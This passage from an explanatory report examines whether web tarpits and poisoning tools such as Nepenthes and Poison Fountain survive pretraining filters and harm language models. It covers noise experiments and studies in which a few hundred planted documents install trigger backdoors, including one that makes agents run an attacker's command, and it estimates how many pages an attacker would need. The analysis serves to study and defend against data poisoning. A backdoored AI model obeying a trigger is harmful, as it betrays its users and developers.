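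The 93.6 percent is what would survive if somebody uploaded the code to a public repository, such as one on GitHub, because StarCoder2's makers collected their code from repositories. A website owner who runs Poison Fountain serves its code on web pages instead. Code that stays there has to get through a text pipeline, and both C4 and FineWeb drop pages with curly brackets, which many programming languages need. Common Crawl had stored ten code documents from Poison Fountain by mid-2026. All ten passed StarCoder2's filters, but StarCoder2's makers would not have looked for them in Common Crawl.

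### Page format

Markov text can survive filtering at high rates. Few Nepenthes pages survived, but the blogger's home-made tarpit also produces Markov text, and 69.1 percent of its pages survived FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6 percent survived C4's.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues imitated the format of the blogger's pages, filled them with their own Markov text, and changed one formal feature at a time. The text was equally meaningless in every version, yet survival under FineWeb ranged from 0 to 91.9 percent. Some features affected survival under both FineWeb and C4, and others under only one. The survival rates for Nepenthes and iocaine therefore apply to those tools as they were in 2026 and could change with a new page template.

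The researchers also tested three sets of documents from earlier studies that are known to change the behaviour of models trained on them. They paired each harmful document with its harmless original and ran both through the filters. Survival rates for the harmful and harmless versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the harmful version survived more often.

### The Nepenthes page in FineWeb

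All these rates come from rebuilt pipelines, which may not behave exactly like the originals. The one check against a real pipeline's output is the published FineWeb collection, which covers crawls up to June 2025. Poison Fountain did not exist by then, but Common Crawl had already captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze.

Two of the relevant crawls had captured 36 of the 53 pages. Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found one of the 36. Its time stamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second, so it clearly came from that capture, and FineWeb's language classifier had scored it at 0.985 for English. The rebuilt pipeline keeps 3.0 percent of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one of the 36 should survive. The search result matches that estimate, though a single page is weak evidence.

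A page that gets into a public corpus can end up in a model's training data without being filtered again. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on DCLM-baseline, FineWeb-Edu and The Stack v2, and its developers chose to rely on the filtering already done by the makers of those collections.

### The odds for a single page

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that text planted by a different method, posting comments on other people's websites, ends up in a corpus. They simulated this without posting anything on real sites. They took archived pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the altered pages through the pipeline for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 model.

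Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had a comment section.
- On pages with comments, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived text extraction.
- Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5 percent passed the filters. The rules of thumb passed 28.8 percent, the language filters passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the rest.

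The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. Graf and colleagues point out that this is larger than it sounds, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3.

A website owner doesn't need to find a page with a comment section, because they can put whatever they like on their own. For them the probability of being able to plant the text is 1, and the calculation becomes

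1 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percent. This is only a rough indication, for several reasons. It assumes that Common Crawl has already captured the page. The other two numbers also come from short comments, averaging 37.5 words, on pages that otherwise contained somebody else's writing. Filters judge a page as a whole, so a comment benefits or suffers from its surroundings. The evidence fits this. Planted comments survived about as well as the natural comments they replaced, and using a language model to polish them over several rounds brought no significant improvement. A page that consists entirely of planted text has no such surroundings, and could do much better or much worse.

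The extraction figure may be too low for an owner's page, since extractors are more likely to drop a comment than the main article. The language figure is certainly too low for an English page. If the page passes the language filters and the other rates stay the same, the estimate rises to about 10 percent. These figures apply to only one pipeline, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of Poison Fountain's text survived, depending on the pipeline.

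Real web pages have similar odds of surviving. *Olmo 3* reports that the model's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rule-based and language filtering left 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced that to 9.7 billion, or 3.8 percent of the original number. The final training mix used text from 3.15 billion web documents, or 1.2 percent of the original number.

### Rewriting by a model

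Newer pipelines often add a step in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted different kinds of text into pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent of the pages. A rare string meant to trigger a hidden behaviour in the finished model survived in 6.7 percent. Planted claims, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault, survived in 65.3 percent. The team didn't test Markov text, which is harder to recognise as rubbish than random characters. A model trying to paraphrase a Markov sentence might delete it or turn it into a sensible sentence that says something false.

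Claims survive rewriting because the rewriting model is supposed to preserve them. In an experiment in *DataOrchestra* (2026), a second model compares each rewritten passage with the original, under instructions that the rewriter "must not alter the meaning of the original material". It also judges whether the rewritten passage is factually correct. A rewrite of a false passage cannot fully meet both requirements.

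Rewriting could even make a model more likely to learn a false claim. The Russian technology company Yandex rewrites useful pages in several forms, such as a story, an old chronicle, or questions and answers, because a model learns facts better when its training data states them in different words. In one experiment in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), adding rewritten versions and questions to encyclopedia pages raised the score on a factual test by 6.9 percentage points compared with repeating the pages. Nobody seems to have tested whether rewriting also helps models learn planted falsehoods, but a rewriting model that doesn't detect the error would presumably treat them like any other claim.

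### What AI companies may do differently

None of the pipelines in these experiments belongs to a leading AI company. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", so we can't assume that OpenAI or Anthropic filters text exactly as FineWeb does. Technical reports from other companies describe some of the possible methods.

Inclusion AI, the Chinese developer of the Ling models, uses perplexity, classifiers and a small language model to find suspicious text. Larger models then sort the problems and write new cleaning rules, which people review. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) also describes an automatic check that removes source code files with structural errors. The perplexity test would probably catch most Markov text. The code check would do little against Poison Fountain, whose code is nearly always valid.

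According to *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the Chinese retailer JD.com uses models to score every web document for factual accuracy, coherence, information density and several other qualities, and keeps only documents with high overall scores. It also uses a quality model to filter code. Of all the methods in these reports, the document scoring comes closest to checking whether text is accurate, which the public pipelines don't do.

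How well a model can filter out planted text depends on how well it can spot the errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Three of the models flagged roughly the right proportion of documents as defective, but not the same documents as the humans. The models were better at detecting false facts and nonexistent functions than broken logic, which often can't be detected without reading the whole document. All six models were small or openly available, and a stronger one would probably do better.

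Running a stronger model over a whole corpus takes a lot of computing, though. Yandex calculated that a fairly small classifier, with 8 billion parameters, would need more than 200,000 GPU hours to process its entire web collection. It uses smaller models to discard most pages first, so the larger one reads only about 5 percent of them.

Strict filters also throw away good pages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that Yandex searched its data for web pages that answered factual test questions. Only 35 percent were in the final corpus. Filters had removed another 24 percent, and the remaining 41 percent had never been in the raw collection. Yandex then collected more pages and redesigned the filters to keep about 95 percent of the relevant ones. That makes sense for a company whose models lack facts, but a well-written page of false facts looks much like the pages Yandex wants to keep,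 so the new filters could keep it too.

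## Does gibberish in the training data make a model worse?

Gibberish probably makes no measurable difference at the shares of training data that websites could plausibly reach. Small models trained on data containing 5 percent random tokens predicted ordinary text almost as well as models trained on clean data. Much larger shares slow learning, and some kinds of noise can make a training run fail. This evidence comes from artificial noise and other low-quality text, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on the output of Nepenthes, iocaine or Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues collected that output but did not train any models on it.

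### The dilution argument

Suppose that a share α of the training documents is noise. The training data is then a mixture:

P(mixture) = α × P(noise) + (1 − α) × P(clean)

Each P is a probability distribution over documents. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to analyse random noise. If α is 0.001, one document in a thousand is noise, and the other 999 are as informative as before.

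A small share doesn't guarantee a small effect, since a few hundred documents can be enough to train in a hidden behaviour. The stronger part of the argument is that a model can learn to treat noise as a separate kind of text. Ru and colleagues compare this to a model trained on both English and French. After a few words of French, the model predicts more French, and having learned French doesn't spoil its predictions on an English page. Similarly, once a page has begun "Gravel eleven beneath saxophone", the best prediction is that almost any word could come next, and the model can learn this without changing its predictions on a normal page.

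We can use loss to show how little gibberish need harm a model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 30. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

These two numbers also imply that a model could recognise ordinary text within a few tokens. A typical token in such text has a probability of 1 in 30 if the page is real and 1 in 50,000 if the page is random, so each one multiplies the odds that the page is real by about 1,700.

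For an ideal predictor, there is a limit on how much the noise can cost. The mixture gives every clean document at least (1 − α) times the probability that it has in clean data alone. Taking logarithms gives

extra loss on a clean document ≤ −ln(1 − α)

This is the total for the whole document. With 20 percent noise, the total is 0.22, or less than 0.0005 per token on a 500-token page.

Real models fall short of ideal predictors because they have finite capacity and training time, and noise can disturb the training procedure itself. The limit also assumes that noise comes in separate documents and isn't scattered through good ones. It applies to average prediction, so a model can stay within it and still answer a particular question wrong.

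### How much could one very large site contribute?

ACPWB, the invented company whose website attracted about a billion crawler requests, is a useful upper example. Suppose that a company collected all 969 million of its pages:

- 969 million pages × 500 tokens ≈ 485 billion tokens
- 485 billion ÷ 240 trillion ≈ 0.2 percent of the raw pool
- 485 billion × 3 percent survival ≈ 15 billion tokens
- 15 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.1 percent of the finished corpus

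Only the number of pages comes from the site's own records. The other figures involve assumptions, some of them generous to the site:

- **Page length.** 500 tokens per page is a guess. If the pages are twice as long, every result doubles.
- **One collector.** The 969 million pages went to many different crawlers. GPTBot made 151 million requests, which would leave about 2.3 billion tokens after filtering, or 0.015 percent of the corpus.
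- **Raw pool.** 240 trillion tokens is the size of a public pool built from all of Common Crawl before 2023. A company's own pool may be larger or smaller.
- **Survival.** 3 percent is the rate at which archived Nepenthes pages got through FineWeb's pipeline in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The rate was about 6 percent for the C4 and DCLM-baseline pipelines. ACPWB's pages are a different kind of text and could do much better. If all of them survived, they would make up about 3 percent of the corpus.
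- **Corpus size.** 15 trillion tokens is a realistic round number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture with 13.73 trillion unique tokens.
- **No duplicates.** The calculation counts every page as new text.

The last assumption could matter most, because ACPWB builds its pages from templates. Removing exact copies alone cut Beam's raw pages from 245 billion to 97 billion. If near-duplicate removal left one ACPWB page in ten, the site's share of the finished corpus would fall to about 0.01 percent.

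Researchers have found far less planted text than that in Common Crawl. Assuming the same length per document, the roughly 4,900 distinct documents from the first half of 2026 would contain about 2.5 million tokens, or about 1 part in 100 million of a 240-trillion-token pool.

### Small models trained on random tokens

Ru and colleagues tested the dilution argument with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They started with a public collection of 8 billion tokens of web text and added random tokens until these made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the data. They made about 100 of the random tokens appear more often than the rest, because real garbage on the web isn't perfectly uniform. They then measured each model's loss on clean text.

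Loss rose by 0.2 percent with 5 percent noise and by about 1 percent with 20 percent noise. Training never collapsed, and the noisy models kept improving for as long as they trained. Part of the increase in loss arose because the noisy models had seen less clean text by the same point in training. On text from Wikipedia and from a repository of scientific papers, models trained with noise did slightly better than the clean one.

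The team also proved a result consistent with these findings. If clean text and noise never begin the same way, and the share of noise is below a certain threshold, a model can't lower its loss on the mixture by sacrificing accuracy on clean text to fit the noise better. Random tokens are so unpredictable that fitting them better would barely reduce the loss.

The paper's warning that noise may harm performance on practical tasks has weaker support. Ru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of each model for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Average accuracy was 71.2 percent for the clean model and 71.3 percent for the model with 20 percent noise. It fell, to 69.8 percent, only for a model trained with a different kind of noise, in which the tokens came mostly from one narrow part of the vocabulary. That drop disappeared with a slightly more complex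 classifier.

Oddly, this model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with the same amount of ordinary random noise. Loss therefore doesn't measure every effect that noise might have.

### More junk than clean text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) went much further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and added two kinds of junk. One was 10,000 made-up words, each three to eight random letters long, in random order. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text.

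The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with the junk however long it trained. The gap closed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, the models trained on shuffled text overtook the one trained on the original sample after about 11 billion tokens, which meant many passes over the data. The only exception was the model trained on the mixture with eight times as much junk, and its loss was still falling when the researchers stopped at 100 billion tokens. Random strings didn't help as consistently, but their disadvantage also shrank as the models grew.

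Shuffled text can help because it still contains information about which words occur together. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" near each other. New material was also unusually valuable here because the sample was small, and the models would otherwise have trained repeatedly on the same pages. A company with trillions of tokens of good text would presumably gain much less from shuffled pages.

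Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate internal components, while a small one has to make them share. They prove this for a much simpler model, a matrix that predicts outputs from inputs. The matrix's rank, r, limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the data mixes several tasks whose inputs are completely distinguishable, the lowest possible error is

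error = σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + unavoidable noise

The σ values measure the strength of each pattern in the mixture, from strongest to weakest. A matrix with enough rank represents every pattern, so the terms before the unavoidable noise are zero, while a matrix with too little rank leaves out the weakest patterns. Rare tasks tend to contribute weak patterns, so a small amount of junk would often be among the first to be left out.

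The start of a document is the one place where no model, however large, can separate the two kinds of text, because it hasn't seen any words yet. When the researchers measured loss on only the first token, the model trained with twice as much shuffled as normal text lost its advantage. This hardly matters in practice, because most uses of a model involve more than a few tokens.

The paper's more general conclusion, that the best filter is eventually no filter, depends on an enormous amount of computation. For the whole 240-trillion-token pool, the researchers estimate that unfiltered data would begin to outperform filtered data at around 10^30 operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10^26, which is 2,000 times less, so companies still have good reason to filter.

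### Damage or wasted training?

A model trained on noise might score worse because the noise damaged what it learned, or because it was trained on less clean text. To tell these two causes apart, we need to compare models trained on the same amount of clean text.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers for such a comparison in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They trained 160-million-parameter models on web text, replacing some of the training sequences with random tokens. The table shows the final loss on clean text after two lengths of training.

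| Share of noise | 10,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

After 10,000 steps, the loss of the model trained on 50 percent noise is 0.191 higher than the clean model's, but it has seen only half as much clean text. After 20,000 steps, it has seen as much clean text as the clean model had after 10,000, and its loss is 3.656, which is 0.029 higher than the clean model's was at that point. So about 85 percent of the original gap came from spending training steps on noise instead of clean text, and the rest may be damage from the noise. The split is approximate because the longer run also lowered its learning rate more gradually.

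Some tests are more sensitive than average loss. Guo and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion parameters and tested them on predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, was 114 for the clean model, 130 with 5 percent noise and 160 with 15 percent. On a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy was 62.7 percent for the clean model, 62.6 with 5 percent noise and 61.6 with 15 percent. The models trained with noise had also seen less clean text, so the results don't separate the effect of the noise itself from the effect of having less clean text.

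At 0.1 percent noise, any effect would be hard to detect. If Ru and colleagues' results scale down in proportion, loss would rise by about 0.004 percent. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, clean models that differed only in their random starting conditions varied by about 0.03 percent.

The wasted computation is easier to estimate, because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If 0.1 percent of the tokens are useless, a 100-day training run spends about two and a half hours on them, so a site owner who wants to waste a company's resources has only a small effect.

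Meaningless text can even be useful. Guo and colleagues gave some models a short warm-up on sequences produced by 1,000 randomly generated neural networks. The sequences meant nothing, but later tokens depended on earlier ones. With 15 percent noise in the ordinary training data, a warmed-up model with 1 billion parameters needed 49 percent less of that data to match the final loss of a model without the warm-up. Models trained on clean text benefited too. A warm-up on random tokens did little, so the benefit seems to come from practice with dependencies between tokens.

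### Junk that looks like good text

The dilution argument is weaker when a model can't distinguish junk from good text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using short biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Because they had generated all the facts, they could calculate how much information a model had stored.

They then added junk until it made up seven-eighths of the training data, and trained for eight times as long so that the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. The junk also consisted of biographies, but of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once. The amount of useful information that the model stored fell by a factor of up to 20. Reduced exposure to the useful facts can't explain the drop, because the model saw them as often as before.

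Longer training repaired most of the damage. A model trained on junk plus 300 exposures to each useful fact stored a third as much as a model trained on 100 exposures without junk. With 1,000 exposures, the junk-trained model stored 1.3 times less than the same junk-free model. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no damage, presumably because the model soon learned those biographies and had nothing more to store from them.

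Allen-Zhu and Li also put a special token in front of every useful biography, which cut the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. After 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. Nobody told the model what the token meant, but it learned that the facts following it were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's domain name could serve the same purpose. The model could then easily set apart a maze confined to one domain, but not planted text spread over thousands of ordinary websites.

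ACPWB's pages are more like these biographies than like random words, because they are readable and full of arbitrary details. But the experiment's data was 87.5 percent junk, nearly a thousand times the share estimated for ACPWB.

Mohri and colleagues make a similar exception to their own conclusion, saying that harmful data could include "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data". They expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if enough pages say so, because the sentence is normal except for its answer.

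They don't think Common Crawl contains much text of this kind. They searched it for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was at least as high in two of the other subjects and slightly lower in medical genetics, at 2.80 to 0.23. These figures describe the web before anyone planted falsehoods on purpose, and the sample is weak evidence about obscure subjects that only a few pages discuss.

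### Junk as the last thing a model reads

The most widely known evidence of harm comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took four already trained models and trained them further on Twitter posts. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. After this training, they briefly fine-tuned the models.

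The researchers trained one of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on different proportions of junk. On a school science test that required written reasoning, it scored 72.1 percent after training only on control posts and 57.2 percent after training only on junk. Most of its errors came from skipping some or all of the reasoning. It may have learned to write short answers from the posts.

The harm depended heavily on the proportion of junk. With half junk, the score was 69.3 percent, and with 20 percent junk it was 71.2 percent, almost the same as the control. The average score on tests of finding information in long documents was 89.7 both with 20 percent junk and with none. The researchers also tried a second definition of junk, based on content quality. Pure junk of this kind gave a science score of 67.7 percent, but replacing a fifth of it with better posts raised the score to 77.6 percent,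 slightly above the control.

These posts were neither gibberish nor planted, and most of the harm occurred when the model was trained on little else during its last stage of pretraining. With so little other text to dilute them, 1.2 million tokens were enough to cause it. Planted text could do similar harm only if a developer used poorly filtered web pages late in training and the planted text made up a large part of that stage.

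### Noise that makes training fail

Random noise can also make a training run diverge, meaning the loss suddenly rises and doesn't recover. A different team from the one that studied the poisoning tools, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They trained each model 20 times with different random seeds, and none of the runs on clean data diverged. With the most harmful noise they found, a 540-million-parameter model never diverged at 30 percent noise and always did at 70 percent.

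Larger models were more vulnerable, especially those with more layers. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 percent of runs with only 5 percent noise. Ru and colleagues saw no divergence at 20 percent, but they used very different noise. They drew random tokens from the entire vocabulary, while the most harmful noise here used only five different tokens and was scattered through real documents. Noise made from fewer different tokens caused more failures, although it hardly mattered which tokens were used.

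Noise from a small vocabulary occurs naturally on web pages that contain long strings of digits and letters, such as codes that identify file versions. Planted gibberish usually has a much larger vocabulary. ShieldFont scatters its decoys through real articles, but the decoys are varied, and they replace existing words rather than inserting new ones, which Zhang, Garg and colleagues found less harmful.

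A known and fairly simple technique called QK-layernorm prevented every failure, even at 70 percent noise. The failures came with abnormally large attention scores, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and QK-layernorm limits these scores. Clean data still gave the best results.

A diverged run is also easy to notice, because developers watch the loss during training. They can go back to an earlier copy of the model, clean the data and continue. That could be expensive, but it is a different problem from a hidden flaw in a finished product.

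### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested very different conditions.

| Study | Kind of junk | Share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Random tokens | 20% | Loss about 1% higher |
| Mohri and colleagues | Shuffled words | Up to 89% | Harmful to the smallest model, mostly helpful to larger ones |
| Guo and colleagues | Random tokens | 50% | Loss 5% higher, mostly from less clean text |
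| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 87.5% | Up to 20 times less useful knowledge stored |
| Xing and colleagues | Short, popular posts | 100% of a late stage | Science score down by 15 points |
| Zhang, Garg and colleagues | Five tokens, scattered | 5% | 15% of runs diverged in the deepest model |

The clearest harm came from junk that resembled the useful data, junk that made up an entire late stage of training, or noise that disrupted the training procedure. Longer training reduced the harm in several experiments. Model size can help or hurt, since larger models separate junk from good text better but deeper ones diverge more easily during training.

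Even the lowest share in the table is about 50 times the estimate for ACPWB. If 3 percent of planted text survived, making up 5 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about 25 trillion raw tokens. That is 50 billion pages with no duplicates, or the output of about 50 websites as productive as ACPWB.

The largest gap in the evidence is about Markov text. A model would need to read further into it than into random words before it could treat the page as noise. Markov text also contains more real information than shuffled text, since many of its phrases are correct. For an ideal predictor, the limit on the extra loss is the same for Markov text as for any other kind of noise.

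The closest experiment is a side test by Guo and colleagues, who began training models with a short run of Markov sequences. The final loss changed by no more than 0.014 in either direction. But the sequences imitated the output of random neural networks, so they lacked the real English phrases that make Nepenthes pages hard to recognise. The sequences also came before the ordinary text instead of being mixed in with it.

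## How can a few hundred documents change a model?

A few hundred documents can train a model to give a particular response if they all teach that response and hardly any other text teaches a different one. Supporters of poisoning often cite an experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor in both small and large models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. The experiment doesn't show that 250 pages of nonsense would make a model worse in general.

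### The 250-document experiment

The experiment was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The largest models therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

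The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three random seeds for each number.

All the planted documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Researchers can measure this behaviour during pretraining, whereas they can measure many other backdoors only after fine-tuning.

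To measure success, the team had each model continue each of 300 excerpts of ordinary text with and without the trigger. They then compared the two continuations' perplexity, which is high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated.

With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, no model reliably acquired the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model.

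In a second experiment, the team planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of planted text from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had been trained on. The backdoor was also very specific, as the model stayed in English when given phrases that only resembled the trigger.

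### Why the number mattered more than the share

Halfway through training, every model in the main experiment had processed about half of its planted documents, but a 13-billion-parameter model had also processed more than 20 times as much clean text as a 600-million-parameter one. If clean text diluted the effect of the planted documents, the backdoor should have appeared later in the larger models, or not at all.

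In the graphs Anthropic published, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters begin to respond after about 100 to 125 planted documents. The smallest models need about 150 to 250, and training them on half or double the normal amount of clean text makes little difference.

The probable reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it teaches the model nothing about what should follow it. We can express this with a simple formula. Suppose a model just reproduces the frequencies in its training data. The probability that it continues a phrase the way the planted text does is then

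p = n / (n + m)

where n is the number of times that planted text continues the phrase and m is the number of times that other text continues it differently. The size of the whole corpus isn't in the formula. Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| Phrase or subject | Planted (n) | Competing (m) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger found nowhere else | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure subject | 250 | 50 | 83% |
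| A well-known subject | 250 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

Planted text therefore has the most influence where little other text competes with it. A rare phrase is the extreme case, but the same reasoning applies to an obscure medicine or a programming library that few people use.

The formula leaves out how a model learns. With 100 documents and no competition, p is also 100 percent, yet those runs failed. Each document changes the model only slightly, so the model has to see many of them. The number of separate training steps that include planted documents may matter too, since models in the German experiment needed more planted documents when many of the documents fell into the same step.

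Dilution could still have some effect, because planted documents are further apart in a larger corpus and the model may partly forget them in between. Larger models learn more from each example, which might offset this. A commercial corpus of 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times the size of the largest one in this experiment, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

### From 250 documents to 250 web pages

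A site owner who installs Poison Fountain or a Markov maze could damage a commercial model with a few hundred pages only if those pages entered the training corpus and all trained the model toward the same behavior, in a context where no other documents trained it differently. That behavior would also have to affect ordinary use.

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, so the documents did not have to be found by a crawler or survive filtering. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker posting comments on other people's websites would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 documents into the training data.

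Site owners have better odds of getting 250 documents into training data by using their own pages. In FineWeb's pipeline, 13 percent of Poison Fountain's text and 3 percent of archived Nepenthes pages survive. At those rates, 250 surviving documents would require about 1,900 captured pages from Poison Fountain or 8,300 from Nepenthes. Common Crawl captured far fewer than that in the first half of 2026, but an AI company's own crawler could easily collect enough.

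A bigger problem for the argument is that the 250 documents all repeated the same pattern, while Poison Fountain's defects hardly ever seem to recur from one document to the next. Training on 250 of Poison Fountain's documents would expose a model to many different defects, most of them only once. The text in a Markov maze contains no consistent claim for a model to learn.

What a model learns from Nepenthes pages also competes with what it learns from real writing. The pages consist of ordinary English phrases, and a training corpus contains an enormous amount of real writing that continues those phrases sensibly. A model could learn to continue Markov text with more Markov text, but only a prompt that already reads like Markov text would trigger this, and few users would ever type one.

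Finally, an attacker wants a backdoor to go unnoticed, so it should leave ordinary output unchanged. The models in the main experiment wrote normally without the trigger, as intended. Someone who wants to make a model visibly worse for everybody has nearly the opposite goal.

### A more complicated behaviour

Models easily learn to write gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models that carry out tasks on a computer, and planted text meant to make them run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They pretrained the models, which had up to 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. As in the 250-document experiment, they put the planted text directly into the corpus.

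With 2,500 planted documents, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of test prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed and the result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents isn't a general threshold for changing a model's behaviour.

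The backdoor became much stronger when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the corpus. In the largest model, it worked about 10 percent of the time with one trigger and 93 percent with another, and larger models were consistently more vulnerable. General ability didn't suffer, however. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on five standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model, so even a serious backdoor is poor evidence of general damage.

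### General damage depends on the share

The share of bad text does matter for a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and compared each model with a clean one of the same design. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

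Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained.

The researchers also proved that the exponent a should be 2 in a well-behaved mathematical problem. A model that is already as good as possible on clean text is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth valley, where height represents the model's error on clean text. Corrupted text pushes the ball sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom, height increases with the square of that distance, so halving the corrupted text cuts the damage to a quarter.

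In their training runs, the exponent a wasn't a whole number, so this simple picture is incomplete. They suggest that this is partly because of rare but informative examples. In their theory, such examples can lower a below 2, which makes small amounts of corrupted text more harmful than the simple picture predicts.

The exponent matters a lot at the tiny shares that planted text might reach. If the corrupted share falls from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, the damage shrinks by a factor of a million with an exponent of 2, but only a thousand with an exponent of 1. These figures are extrapolations, because the experiments deliberately used larger shares than the backdoor studies did. With either exponent, adding clean text reduces this kind of damage, whereas it barely affected the backdoor.

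### Facts that few pages mention

Individual facts fall between a secret trigger and general writing ability, and the amount of text competing with a planted claim varies widely from fact to fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in training data with how well a model recalled them at six stages of training. Frequency strongly predicted recall, and the relationship was visible early in training. A false claim that contradicts a common fact therefore has to compete with something the model learns early and well.

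Rare facts are easier to displace, but models are already unreliable about them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong, even if every document is correct. So a planted birthday may often replace a wrong guess.

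The Fort Worth Astros are a baseball team that Poison Fountain invented, so almost no real text competes with the planted text about them. But a model is unlikely to mention them unless somebody asks, and nobody has a reason to ask about a team that doesn't exist. Planted text could do more harm on a subject that few pages cover but people do ask about, such as a rare disease.

### Scattered and consistent errors

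Like competing text, a learnable pattern in the true answers can sometimes correct a false claim, if the false answers have no such pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

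The test was how much probability a model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

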